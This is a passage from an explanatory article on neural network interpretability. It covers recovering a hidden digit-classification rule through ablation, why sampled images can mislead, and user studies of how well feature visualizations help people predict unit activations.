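Here xᵢ is the value of a pixel, from 0 to 255, and cᵢ is the value of the same pixel in the hint, from 0 to 1. Images with a score between −17,305 and −7,762 belong to group 0 and all others to group 1, so group 1 contains digits that are either much like the hint or much like its negative. The rule matched 96.2% of the network's answers, and Casper confirmed it.

The synthetic images suggested the rule, but the solvers tested it by intervening in the network. They identified 48 units that detect the 1 and 31 that detect its negative. When they switched off the 48, the network's answers fell to chance for images similar to the 1 and hardly changed for the rest. Switching off the 31 had the opposite effect. The solvers also swapped the units' activations between images that the rule treats alike, which left 93 to 94% of the answers unchanged.

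Sampling from all possible images under this rule would have been badly misleading. Suppose the hint has 78 white pixels and the rest black. Random static has an average score of about −40,000, with a standard deviation of about 1,000, so practically every possible image belongs to group 1. Fair samples from group 1 would be static, with no trace of the 1 or its negative.

Samples from group 0 would be more misleading. Most images in the group have scores just above −17,305, and reaching that score from −40,000 requires a darker background and a brighter stroke. The average sample would show a 1 with a brightness of about 185 on a background of about 70. A researcher would naturally conclude that group 0 means "looks like a 1", although real digits that closely resemble the hint belong to group 1. These figures describe the rule, and the trained network might respond to static differently.

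### Do synthetic images help people predict a network?

If an image explains what a unit responds to, people who study the image should be able to predict how the unit will respond to other images. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this with 323 online participants in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different square covered, and chose the copy they thought activated a unit of Inception-V1 more strongly.

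Participants were right 60% of the time with no other information and 67% of the time after seeing synthetic images that maximized the unit's activation. Real photographs that strongly activated the unit helped just as much, with 66 to 67% correct. In an earlier, simpler task from *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), real photographs helped more than synthetic images.

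Newer synthetic images are easier to understand. Görgün and colleagues compared theirs with older kinds in a study of 58 people. In the hardest task, participants had to work out what the network encodes without any hints, and their answers were much closer to the correct class with the newer images. This task is a good test of whether people can name a class from its image, but it doesn't test whether they can predict what happens when the input changes.

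Some earlier scores also overstate how much people understood. In one common test, people see images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it more. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the range, which contain almost no information about the unit. People should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for another because they could still rule out an answer that resembled the weakly activating images. With the original images, they had scored 83% and 80%. Subtracting the new baselines leaves about 23 and 26 points, which reverses the order of the two networks.

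Colin and colleagues therefore designed tests that people could not pass by eliminating a wrong answer. People studied a synthetic image, nine real photographs and maps of where a feature appeared in them. They then either clicked where they expected the feature in a new photograph or described it in words. On the clicking test, where chance is 50, features from a standard classifier scored 86 and those from five other networks scored between 71 and 80.

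People's confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. They were most confident in describing the features of DINOv2, a network trained without labels, yet it had the lowest score on the clicking test, and people's descriptions of its features agreed least. Someone who looks through a batch of sampled inputs and feels sure of the pattern could also be wrong. To check, researchers could ask people who have studied the samples to predict which of two altered real digits gets the higher logit, and compare their accuracy with that of people who have seen no samples.
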